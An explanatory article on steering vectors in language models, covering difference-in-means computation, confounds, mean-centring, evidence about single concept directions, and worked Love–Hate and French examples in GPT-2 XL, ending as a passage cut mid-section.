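# Why steering vectors capture abstract concepts, and how many samples the averaging needs

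## What a steering vector is and how it is computed

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. The model's parameters and the prompt stay the same. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, give the example of a user who proposes to eat only dessert at every meal. When they add a vector for sycophancy (agreeing with users in order to please them) to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta, the model replies that this is a great idea. When they subtract the vector instead, it replies that desserts are high in sugar and fat and make a poor diet.

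Most steering vectors are differences between two averages. A researcher collects texts that show a concept and texts that show its opposite or lack it, records the model's internal state on each text, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. The texts may differ in topic and wording, but the resulting vector often changes how strongly the model's output expresses the broad concept, and carries over little from any single text. This kind of steering belongs to a wider family of methods that *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) calls representation engineering. Other papers use "activation engineering" or "activation steering" for much the same thing.

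### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and gets back a vector, which in Llama 2 7B Chat is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through 32 layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, transforms the result, and adds its output to the vector it received. The running sum at each token position, which keeps the same 4,096-number size through every layer, is called the residual stream. Steering papers cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for this term. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to pick the next token, and starts again on the longer text.

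An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. It depends on all the text up to that point, so the word "bank" has one activation in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. It also depends on the layer. According to the literature reviewed in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, early layers hold mostly grammar and local word meaning, while middle and later layers hold more abstract content. Panickssery and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 2, where, about a third of the way through the layers, the activations for answers that show a behaviour begin to separate from those for answers that do not. For refusal, the two groups appear abruptly between layers 9 and 10. The researchers then tried steering at each layer and got the largest effects at layer 13 and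 its neighbours. Later studies of the same model have mostly used layer 13.

Steering changes the residual stream at the chosen layer by one addition:

a′ = a + λv

Here a is the activation, v is the steering vector and λ is the steering strength. A negative λ pushes the output away from the concept. The later layers process a′ exactly as they would have processed a, and because each builds on the same running vector, the shift affects everything downstream. Panickssery and colleagues make this addition at every token position after the user's prompt, so it affects each new word of the reply. It adds negligible computation at run time. However, human readers and a language model used as a grader both rated the text as worse when λ was large.

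### The difference in means

The standard steering vector is the difference in means. Suppose there are N contrastive pairs, each made of a positive text and a negative text that differ in the target concept and agree in as much else as possible. Write aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ for the activations of the two texts in pair i, both at the same layer. Then

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = mean of the aᵢ⁺ − mean of the aᵢ⁻

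The two forms are equal, so the vector does not depend on which positive text is paired with which negative one. Pairing still matters because it forces the two groups of texts to match in topic and format.

In a toy model, each activation has only two numbers. The positive texts have activations (5, 2) and (4, 0), and their negative partners have (1, 1) and (2, 1). The pair differences are (4, 1) and (2, −1), and their mean, (3, 0), is the steering vector. Subtracting the negative mean (1.5, 1) from the positive mean (4.5, 1) gives the same vector. Steering a new text with activation (0, 4) at strength 2 adds (6, 0), which gives (6, 4). The second number doesn't change because the steering vector's second component is zero.

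Researchers compare vectors using cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (4, 1) and (2, −1), the sum is 8 − 1 = 7 and the lengths are about 4.12 and 2.24, so the cosine similarity is about 0.76. Two vectors with the same direction score 1, perpendicular ones score 0 and opposite ones score −1. In 4,096 dimensions, unlike in two, a pair of random directions almost always has a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero, so even a value of 0.3 is far larger than chance would produce.

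Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, states it as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to linear directions in a model's activation space. Braun considers the strong version, that all or nearly all features have such a direction, almost certainly false for transformers, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Steering requires only a weak version, in which the concept the researcher wants to control corresponds at least approximately to a direction.

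### From one prompt pair to hundreds

The method began with a single pair of prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which runs a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's, and adds the scaled difference to the activations of a new prompt. It requires no training or dataset, and a researcher can try a new vector in moments.

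Panickssery and colleagues, who shared an author with the earlier work, objected that steering with a single pair did not work consistently across behaviours, stopped working when the prompt changed, and had been tested on only one model, GPT-2-XL. (Turner and colleagues later added tests on two newer model families, OPT and Llama 3.) Their method, Contrastive Activation Addition, replaces the single pair with a dataset. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question written twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. The activations come from the position of that letter. The datasets ranged from 290 pairs for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) to 1,000 for sycophancy and for hallucination. Much of the literature cites the paper as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), which is the conference version and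 uses the first author's other surname.

The paper says that averaging over hundreds of diverse pairs reduces "noise in the steering vector" and so encodes the behaviour more precisely. It justifies the format separately: only the answer varies within a pair, so the rest of the prompt cancels in the subtraction. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper offers them as grounds for the design and reports no experiment that compares smaller datasets with larger ones. It does show that the finished vectors have an effect. On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility, the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at strength 1 and fell to 0.45 at strength −1. In the same test for sycophancy, the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when the researchers added the vector meant to raise it.

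### Two test beds

Much of the later evidence comes from two collections of test material. The older one is based on *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), which used language models to write the test questions. This produced 154 datasets, and crowdworkers who checked the examples agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. The datasets relevant to steering each cover one behaviour or attitude with about 1,000 two-choice questions. For instance, a question in the myopic reward dataset offers $10 now or $100 after a week, and the answer that matches the behaviour is $10 now.

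In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 40 datasets, most of them from this collection. They randomised which letter stood for the positive answer, because otherwise the average could pick up the difference between the tokens "A" and "B" instead of the behaviour. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used 36 of the datasets and only Llama 2 7B Chat, at layer 13. They computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. They acknowledge that this is a narrow base, since it covers only one model, now old, choosing between two answers.

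The two-answer format allows an exact measurement. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. The measure is the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Suppose this difference is −2 without steering and 0.5 with it. The effect of steering on this question is then +2.5, and the probability of the matching answer, counting only the two answers, rises from about 12% to about 62%.

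Tan and colleagues summarise a vector's effect by measuring the logit difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitting a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength adds about 2 to the logit difference. The slope can describe the average over a dataset or a single question, and a positive average can hide many questions on which steering towards the behaviour makes the matching answer less likely. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable, even if the model's chosen answer doesn't change. Braun and colleagues use a simpler test, whether the logit difference falls when they add the vector at strength 1, and by that test about a third of all their samples are anti-steerable. They also use "steerability" more broadly, to cover both the size of the effect and its reliability, which is more useful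 for deciding whether a vector works.

The second test bed, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a steered model can still write a sensible paragraph, which the numbers above don't measure. It draws 500 concepts for each of its tasks from the labels of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The concepts are open-ended and can be as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge. The standard training set has 144 examples per concept. Half are replies that another language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote when told to include the concept. The other half are ordinary replies by the model under test to separately drawn instructions, and these are reused for every concept. AxBench therefore has no contrastive pairs, and its difference in means compares two loosely matched groups. It averages over the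 tokens of whole texts, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition uses only the activation at a single answer letter.

The tests use Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each steered model answers ten general instructions per concept, and a language model grades every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it is relevant to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade pulls it down. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. A vector that makes the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" without end therefore scores 0. Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half, so a strength that happens to suit a few prompts cannot inflate the result. This test is harder than the two-answer tests, and plain prompting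 scored higher than any steering method in the comparison.

The amount of data used to compute a vector varies widely between these studies. Turner and colleagues used one pair, AxBench used 72 positive and 72 negative examples per concept, Braun and colleagues used 250 pairs, and Panickssery and colleagues used up to 1,000. In all of them, the examples contain much besides the target concept. A question about short-sighted choices, for example, is also about dollars, cupcakes, or the length of a week. Why does averaging preserve the short-sightedness but mostly remove the dollars and cupcakes, and how many samples does it take before the concept outweighs what is left of them?

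## Why averaging leaves the concept the samples share

Averaging keeps whatever separates the positive texts from the negative ones in every pair, and weakens whatever varies from pair to pair. In the questions about short-sighted choices, the preference for an early reward appears in every pair, while dollars and cupcakes appear only in some. The procedure treats abstract and concrete features alike, so if the short-sighted answers always mentioned dollars and the patient ones never did, the vector would represent dollars too.

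### Three cancellations

Treat an activation as a sum of parts, each standing for some property of the text. For pair i, write

aᵢ⁺ = m + tᵢ + c + k + eᵢ⁺

aᵢ⁻ = m + tᵢ + eᵢ⁻

The part m is common to all text. The part tᵢ is common to the two texts of this pair, and covers such things as topic and format. The target concept contributes c. The confound k is an unwanted feature that also distinguishes positive from negative texts throughout the dataset. Whatever remains, eᵢ⁺ and eᵢ⁻, belongs to the individual text, for instance an unusual adjective. If the negative texts show the opposite of the concept instead of merely lacking it, c stands for the whole distance between the two. The pair difference is then

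dᵢ = c + k + eᵢ, where eᵢ = eᵢ⁺ − eᵢ⁻

and the average over N pairs is

v = c + k + (1/N) Σ eᵢ

Subtraction has removed m, which every activation contains, and pairing has removed tᵢ, which both texts in a pair contain. Averaging shrinks the sampling noise eᵢ, which by definition has a mean of zero over all the pairs the researcher might have written. Averaging over more pairs (a larger N) shrinks it further.

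The confound remains after all three steps because general text does not share it, the negative partner lacks it, and it is the same in every pair. The concept c and the confound k enter the algebra in the same way, and differ only in that the researcher intended to capture c. Averaging more pairs of the same kind therefore estimates c + k more precisely but does not reduce k.

Without pairs, the topics cancel only if the two groups cover them in the same proportions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a difference in means can otherwise encode topic, writing style or length, and that some imbalance can remain even after researchers try to balance the data.

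The algebra also assumes that the concept contributes the same c to every pair. Differences in c's direction are a more serious problem than differences in its strength. If the texts differ only in how formal they are, the average has an intermediate length and the same direction.

### An example with formal and informal sentences

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a formality vector from pairs of instructions. In one pair, the positive instruction is "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and the other is "Text a friend about how the quarter went." Both are about the quarter, so that topic cancels, but they differ in medium and recipient as well as formality. If every pair contrasted an email with a text message to a friend, the vector would contain email and friendship along with formality.

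Suppose a researcher writes a formal and an informal sentence on each of four topics: an unpaid bill, a doctor's advice, a delayed flight and a dinner invitation. The formal sentence about the bill is "Kindly remit the outstanding balance at your earliest convenience" and the informal one is "Pay up when you can." The values below are invented. They give the formal sentence's score on each feature minus the informal sentence's.

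| Feature | Bill | Doctor | Flight | Dinner | Mean of the four | Mean of four pairs about bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Formality | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sentence length | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Accounting jargon | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Medical jargon | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Airline jargon | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
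| Menu French | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Cheerfulness | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging across the four topics makes formality stand out and reduces each kind of jargon to a quarter of its strength. Twenty topics would reduce each to 0.15. With four pairs about bills, accounting jargon stays almost as strong as formality, and a postcard steered with that vector might start to mention balances and remittances. More pairs about bills would not help. Sentence length remains in both cases, and to remove it the researcher would have to write some short formal sentences and some long informal ones.

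So the more diverse the samples are, the more general the concept that remains after averaging. Features that only some of the pairs share also remain, but more weakly. For example, a feature that appears in a quarter of the pairs stays in the average at a quarter of its strength.

### Genre stories before and after centring

The part m is large enough to hide everything else. In GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 48 layers, activations cluster around a point far from zero. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023), a blog post, showed the effect with 200 ChatGPT-written stories per genre. It applied the logit lens to each genre's average activation, which means converting the average into token scores with the same table the model uses for its final activation. At layer 29, the highest-scoring tokens for fantasy, science fiction and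 sports were all "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful", in that order.

The remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts the average activation over general text. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) estimated that average from 200 passages of an open copy of GPT-2's training data. After they subtracted it from the averages for the same stories, the fantasy average projected to "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", the science fiction average to "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports average to "victorious", "triumph" and "cheering".

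Averaging also keeps any other feature that every sample shares. In the blog post, all the sports texts were stories, so their average is roughly sports + stories + m, and centring removes only m. One centred sports vector projected to "swirling", "clenched", "pounding" and "longing", words more typical of dramatic fiction than of sport. When ojorgensen subtracted the average over stories of several genres instead, the words became "applause", "cheering", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

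Centring changes behaviour as well as word lists. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations over worked examples of a task, such as giving a country's capital. They then added the result to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to make it perform the task without examples. Across six tasks at layer 15, accuracy was 29.2% with the raw average and 45.7% with the centred one. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation. Centring did not help at every layer, and Llama 2's activations are much less off-centre than GPT-2's, so centring may help Llama 2 less.

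A difference in means removes m without this extra step. Mean-centring is useful when a concept, such as fantasy, has no natural opposite. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a similar fallback that uses the average over the full dataset in place of the negative texts.

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Read separately, both prompts produced lists of function words such as "not" and "more" at the middle layers. Their difference produced "delicious" and "flavor". But the difference from a single pair includes every way the two texts differ. At layer 20, it had a component of +21 along a direction for edibility, −20 along one for being a pet, and +15 along one for temperature.

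To isolate the food meaning, Tuomi contrasted "hot dog" with five other dogs (cold, angry, old, pet and stray) and averaged the results. In Pythia-1.4B, the best food word ranked 17th with the single pair and 3rd with the average. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from 60th to 20th, which is still too low to appear in a short list. Tuomi chose the published cases as the most illustrative of several hundred, so they demonstrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often it works this well.

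### Why the mean, and not the direction of most variation

Another popular way to turn pair differences into one vector is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences vary most. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show how PCA can miss the concept. If each positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v*, then every pair difference is v*, and so is their mean. PCA can't find v* in this case because the differences don't vary.

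Noise makes this worse. If the pair differences are (3, 2) and (3, −2), their mean is (3, 0). Standard PCA first subtracts that mean, which leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), and then returns the vertical direction, perpendicular to the shared shift. In terms of the decomposition, it has discarded c + k and returned the largest part of the sampling noise. Without the subtraction, PCA would recover the direction of v* in the ideal case, though possibly with the wrong sign.

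Im and Li also prove that, among all fixed vectors v, the mean of the pair differences minimises the expected squared distance between the shifted negative activation and its positive partner, E‖a⁺ − a⁻ − v‖². If d is the pair difference and d̄ is its true mean, this error equals E‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖². The first term does not depend on v, and the second is zero only when v = d̄. This standard property of averages guarantees the best estimate of c + k, which includes the confound. It also concerns distances between activations, which do not necessarily predict what the model writes.

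In their experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, the mean also steered best on multiple-choice questions. The researchers compared it with two PCA vectors and the weights of a linear classifier, and the mean gave the matching answer the highest average probability for all seven behaviours tested. For corrigibility, that probability was 86% with the mean, 79% with the classifier and 64% with PCA of the differences. The results were closer in free-form answers, where the classifier did best on three behaviours.

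The multiple-choice gap may partly reflect the length of the PCA vectors. They had length 1, and the largest steering strength in the search was 3, too small to make up for their short length. The two PCA methods also scored within half a point of each other on every behaviour, which suggests that neither had much effect on the model. A plot of the corrigibility activations supports the argument about direction more clearly, because the positive and negative groups separated along a line nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector.

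Adding the mean difference lowered the probability of the matching answer on questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer. This happened for all seven behaviours, and the drop was 53 percentage points for survival instinct. The vector is the shift that takes a negative activation to a positive one, so adding it to an activation that is already positive moves that activation away from where the positive ones lie.

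Later work modifies the average. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) treats the pair differences as noisy samples around one true direction. It scales each difference to length 1 before summing, so that an unusually long difference cannot dominate the sum. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) tested a continuous range of vectors between the mean difference and a vector that corrects for the spread of the activations. Whether an intermediate vector worked better than the mean difference depended on the concept, the layer, the texts and how the vector was applied.

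### When the concept has no single direction

Averaging can only find a direction that the model uses across contexts. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) formalizes this as the requirement that the activation difference between any two inputs that differ only in the concept be a scaled copy of one fixed vector. Separability is a weaker requirement, because a classifier may tell formal from informal texts perfectly even if formality shifts the activation one way in letters and another in speeches.

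Averaging can find a common direction only if the samples share one. Suppose formality had length 4 in each of the four topics above but pointed in four perpendicular directions. The mean would have length 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of them. With a hundred perpendicular directions, the mean would have length 0.4 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each. The concept would average out as sampling noise does, and adding more topics would shrink it further.

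Some concepts have a stable direction. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) projected the differences between matched words onto an estimated concept direction. The projections were mostly positive for male–female and English–French pairs, while those for random word pairs centred on zero. The pattern was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list gender, sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning among the features that researchers have found as single directions. They also list exceptions, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. A vector for "one day later", averaged over the whole week, would be zero, because the seven steps end where they started. The survey argues that any such finding holds only for a given model,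 layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, provide the most direct evidence against a single direction for each concept. They tested 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each context, they used the model's derivatives to calculate which small change to the activation would most raise the probability of words that express the concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers they were more alike, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. A direction from one context, applied in another, achieved at most 40% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction.

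These figures are weaker evidence against averaging than they seem. If many directions have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.2, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with their mean, so averaging can find even a modest common part. Some of the variation may also come from the measure, because the words that can express trust or a place name depend on the sentence. Shafran and Geva also found that difference-in-means vectors influenced the model's output 90.4% more than random directions did, counting influence of any kind. But in contexts where a vector fitted the concept badly, it could suppress the concept instead of promoting it, which may explain some of the anti-steerable inputs that Tan and colleagues found.

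Other results also suggest that an average is a compromise between contexts. Braun computed vectors from the same datasets in seven prompt formats. The vectors' cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects on the model were similar, so there was no unique direction for the average to recover. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that content a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can later be represented as non-factual, and that the same steering direction can then have a very different effect.

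Researchers disagree about how to revise the theory. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) keeps a fixed direction for each concept and attributes the variation between samples to interference from other concepts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) proposes that a concept's representations change with context while the relations among them stay stable. On the second view, a steering vector should work best in contexts similar to those its samples came from.

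### Other reasons a vector can look abstract

Averaging may be only part of the explanation, because the middle layers, where most researchers steer, already represent broad features. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) found that the future tense and grammatical errors were most visible around layers 3 to 5, while relations and analogies peaked in the middle layers of its larger model. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), which compares models with brain recordings, describes the intermediate layers as a phase in which the model builds higher-order features. If so, even a single pair would give a fairly abstract vector at the right layer.

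Selection is another explanation. People who compute steering vectors mostly want broad concepts, such as honesty, refusal or French, so they collect samples that share one. AxBench shows that the same calculation applies just as well to concepts as narrow as the Golden Gate Bridge.

A vector may also look broad because it combines several narrow concepts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) made a "medical" vector by subtracting the average activation over general instructions and replies from the average over medical research questions and answers. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between individual activations. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoder separated the vector into cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease. Steering with any one of these changed the model's answers more consistently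 than steering with the whole vector.

Part of that improvement came from filtering the candidate directions, as Hiramatsu and colleagues showed by applying the same filter to random pair differences. Still, the filter argument predicts a bundle when no single feature occurs in all the samples, because averaging keeps each feature in proportion to how often it occurs. In the same study, a vector averaged from a varied set of unsafe replies at another layer of the same model came out narrow, and mostly made the model write about cyberattacks.

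Separating these explanations requires changing one thing at a time. With the layer and concept fixed, a vector averaged from samples on one topic should carry that topic, while one averaged from varied samples should not. If both vectors were equally general, the middle layers would explain the generality. With the samples fixed, computing the vector at every layer would show whether it is general only in the middle layers. Computing vectors for deliberately narrow concepts would test whether the generality comes from researchers' choice of concepts.

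Subtracting the average for stories from the average for sports stories changed the result at a fixed layer, as did averaging over five kinds of dog, which favours the filter explanation. The evidence about layers is inconsistent. The appendix by Jorgensen and colleagues lists "Elven", "warrior" and "enchantment" for centred fantasy stories at layer 1 of GPT-2 XL. That would mean averaging yields a genre long before the middle layers. But ojorgensen lists the same words for layer 29, so one of the two labels is presumably wrong. None of these studies varies sample diversity, layer and breadth of concept independently, and the filter and the middle layers could easily both contribute.

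### Do models respond to these directions more than to others?

If averaging recovers something the model computes with, a small push along the resulting vector should disturb the later layers more than an equal push in an arbitrary direction. This idea builds on work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that small changes to an activation have little effect, and that a push towards another real activation takes effect at a smaller size than a push in a random direction.

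*Finding features in Transformers*, a research update with preliminary results, applied the test to contrastive directions. The researchers computed differences in means from thirty matched prompts per class, for English against Mandarin, Python against Haskell, and male against female. They then took the last-token activation of held-out prompts at an early layer, gradually rotated it towards the difference vector without changing its length, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved.

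Across the three models tested (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B), contrastive directions produced a strong response at much smaller rotation angles than random directions did. The random directions were differences between activations on unrelated web texts, a harder baseline to beat than arbitrary vectors. Most sparse autoencoder directions behaved like the random ones. For English and Mandarin in Gemma, the result held when the researchers added the vector instead of rotating the activation, measured changes in the output probabilities, or intervened at layer 8 instead of layer 2. In Qwen 3, about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin at a rotation of roughly 20 degrees, close to the angle where the internal response peaked.

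This result is especially useful because it includes early layers, and abstraction in the middle layers cannot explain vectors taken from layer 2. However, the three concepts are unusually clear-cut. A model can recognise Mandarin or Haskell from the tokens alone, which may not be true of honesty. A strong response also does not show that the vector contains only the intended concept, because a confound that the model uses would produce an equally strong response.

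Autoencoder directions may not always perform poorly. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that they had more or less effect than its baseline depending on the type of autoencoder and how many directions the autoencoder used at once.

A follow-up, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), compared single contrastive directions with mixtures of them and found that the single directions drew the stronger response. If the single directions were themselves arbitrary mixtures, they should have had no such advantage. So for these concepts at least, the average seems to lie close to a direction that the model processes as a unit.

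## Love–hate and English–French, built step by step

Turner and colleagues built the love–hate and English–French vectors in 2023 to steer GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Researchers now compute language vectors in much stronger models, sometimes from millions of tokens, but the early versions are small enough to follow token by token. The love–hate vector worked with a single pair of words, while the French vector failed with a single pair and worked only with several dozen mixed sentences.

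### "Love" minus "Hate" in GPT-2 XL

The method starts with two one-word prompts, "Love" and "Hate". GPT-2 XL treats "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the researchers padded "Love" with a space to make the lengths match. They ran the model on each prompt, recorded the activations just before layer 6, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at each position. Then they multiplied the differences by 5 and added them, at the same point in the model, to the first positions of a new prompt, "I hate you because".

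| Position | Prompt to steer | Positive prompt | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | start marker |
| 1 | I | Love | H |
| 2 | hate | (space) | ate |
| 3 | you | | |
| 4 | because | | |

At position 0, both prompts have the same marker with nothing before it, so the difference is zero and the addition changes only the activations for "I" and "hate". The change reaches the rest of the text through attention, the step in which each layer brings in information from earlier tokens. This early method adds a short sequence of vectors, one per position, whereas later methods add one fixed vector at every new token.

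Without steering, the model continued the prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With steering, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The researchers picked that example from 30 attempts because it was striking. They picked a second example, with the same settings, from only three attempts. In that one, the steered model wrote "you're a wonderful person".

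Those samples are the evidence for love–hate in GPT-2 XL. The measurements on that model used a wedding vector instead. At its best layer, more than 90% of continuations contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without steering. Turner and colleagues measured love–hate in two newer models, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), where the task was to continue film reviews in the opposite sentiment. For negative reviews, the share of continuations that a classifier judged positive rose from 44.5% to 56.4% in OPT and from 41.7% to 66.9% in Llama 3. An appendix gives OPT's gain as 21 percentage points, which does not match these figures.

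The text also became less fluent, and the paper's measure of disfluency more than doubled in both models. The paper reports the best result to date for turning negative reviews positive, but only with Llama 3. On OPT, an older method called PREADD reached 62.4%, though it reduced fluency much more. The vector had a smaller effect on toxic language. On prompts that tend to provoke it, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3.

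### Why one pair can be enough

A vector built from one pair contains the concept, any confound, and all of that pair's sampling noise. The love–hate pair has little noise because its prompts are so short. Both are single capitalised English words for strong feelings, placed at the start of a text. Subtraction removes these shared features and leaves the contrast in feeling, along with differences in spelling, word frequency and tokenization.

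Much of the remaining noise may also have little effect on the model's output. Turner and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, and GPT-2 XL's continuations looked much the same as before. At ten times that length, the text changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent. The random vectors shifted the token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but they didn't steer the text toward any recognisable topic. Random noise like this would do little harm to a single-pair vector, but noise that encodes something meaningful, such as a particular phrase, is more of a problem.

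The model's processing also contributes. When the researchers took the "Anger" and "Calm" vectors from the token table and added their difference at layer 20, the text became hardly any angrier. Activations from just before layer 2 sometimes worked at layer 20, and activations from layer 20 worked better. The earlier layers had evidently turned the word into something more useful for steering than its vector in the token table, which supports the idea that depth accounts for some of the abstraction.

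Finally, the researchers searched for pairs that worked by trying different prompts, usually with strengths from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect, and the length of the vector did not explain the difference. In Llama 1 13B, love–hate worked again while anger–calm did not. Trying many single pairs and keeping the best amounts to rejecting the noisy ones by hand. Averaging reduces the noise without that search, though the researchers had not yet tried it when they first published these results.

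### Is "Hate" needed, and must the words line up?

The paper describes "Love" alone as less effective than the difference between "Love" and "Hate". Its example is a single continuation of "I hate you because", which began "you're a jerk". But that test used layer 10 and strength 3, while the successful love–hate example used layer 6 and strength 5, so the comparison changes the layer and strength as well as the negative prompt.

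A commenter on the 2023 work informally compared "Love" alone with "Love" minus "Hate" at equal strength, rating the outputs without knowing which vector had produced them. The commenter judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times, with several ties. Each was judged more coherent 13 times. A fair coin tossed 27 times gives a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 about 70% of the time, so the trial found no difference, although with one rater it could easily have missed a modest one.

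The commenter suspected that the software library was removing a constant offset from the activations, which is what the subtraction was supposed to do. One of the original researchers replied that the library's adjustment doesn't change the model's computation, and the commenter withdrew the explanation. The researcher also said that the preference for pairs came from early tests, probably not with love–hate, and that there was no experiment to cite. The benefit of subtracting "Hate" was therefore never properly established for this vector.

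That is surprising, because "Love" alone still contains the large component that all GPT-2 activations share. A possible explanation is that GPT-2 rescales each activation before a layer uses it. After rescaling, a position with five added copies of the "Love" activation is about five-sixths "Love", much as if the word had replaced the original token, and GPT-2 is trained to process ordinary words. This explanation would not justify leaving the shared component in when a method adds the same vector at every position.

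Another experiment from 2023 suggests that the two prompts do not need to match word for word. The experimenter had ChatGPT write candidate prompt pairs for a wedding vector in GPT-2 XL, and had GPT-3 judge whether the steered text mentioned weddings. One of the best pairs was "Wedding Planning Adventures" minus "Adventures in self-discovery", whose words do not match position by position. A commenter proposed that by the layer where the activations are taken, attention has gathered the meaning of the whole phrase into its later positions. The difference between the phrases would then matter much more than which tokens share a position. Nobody in the discussion tested this explanation.

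The same experimenter added the three best wedding vectors together, each at a third of its usual strength. The combined vector scored higher than any of the three, mainly because it failed on fewer prompts. This was an early sign that averaging helps, but the judge rewarded any mention of weddings, however forced. For example, after a sentence about science as an antidote to superstition, the steered model started discussing whether it was a wedding expert.

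### A French vector from three sentences

The original researchers spent about an hour looking for a French vector without finding one. When they subtracted "My name is" from "Je m'appelle" at layer 6 with strength 5, GPT-2 XL still wrote English sentences such as "The 'appelle' is a mare." The pair differed in language but also contained a particular French phrase, which showed up more clearly in the output than the language did.

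A commenter then posted a recipe that worked, using GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the family:

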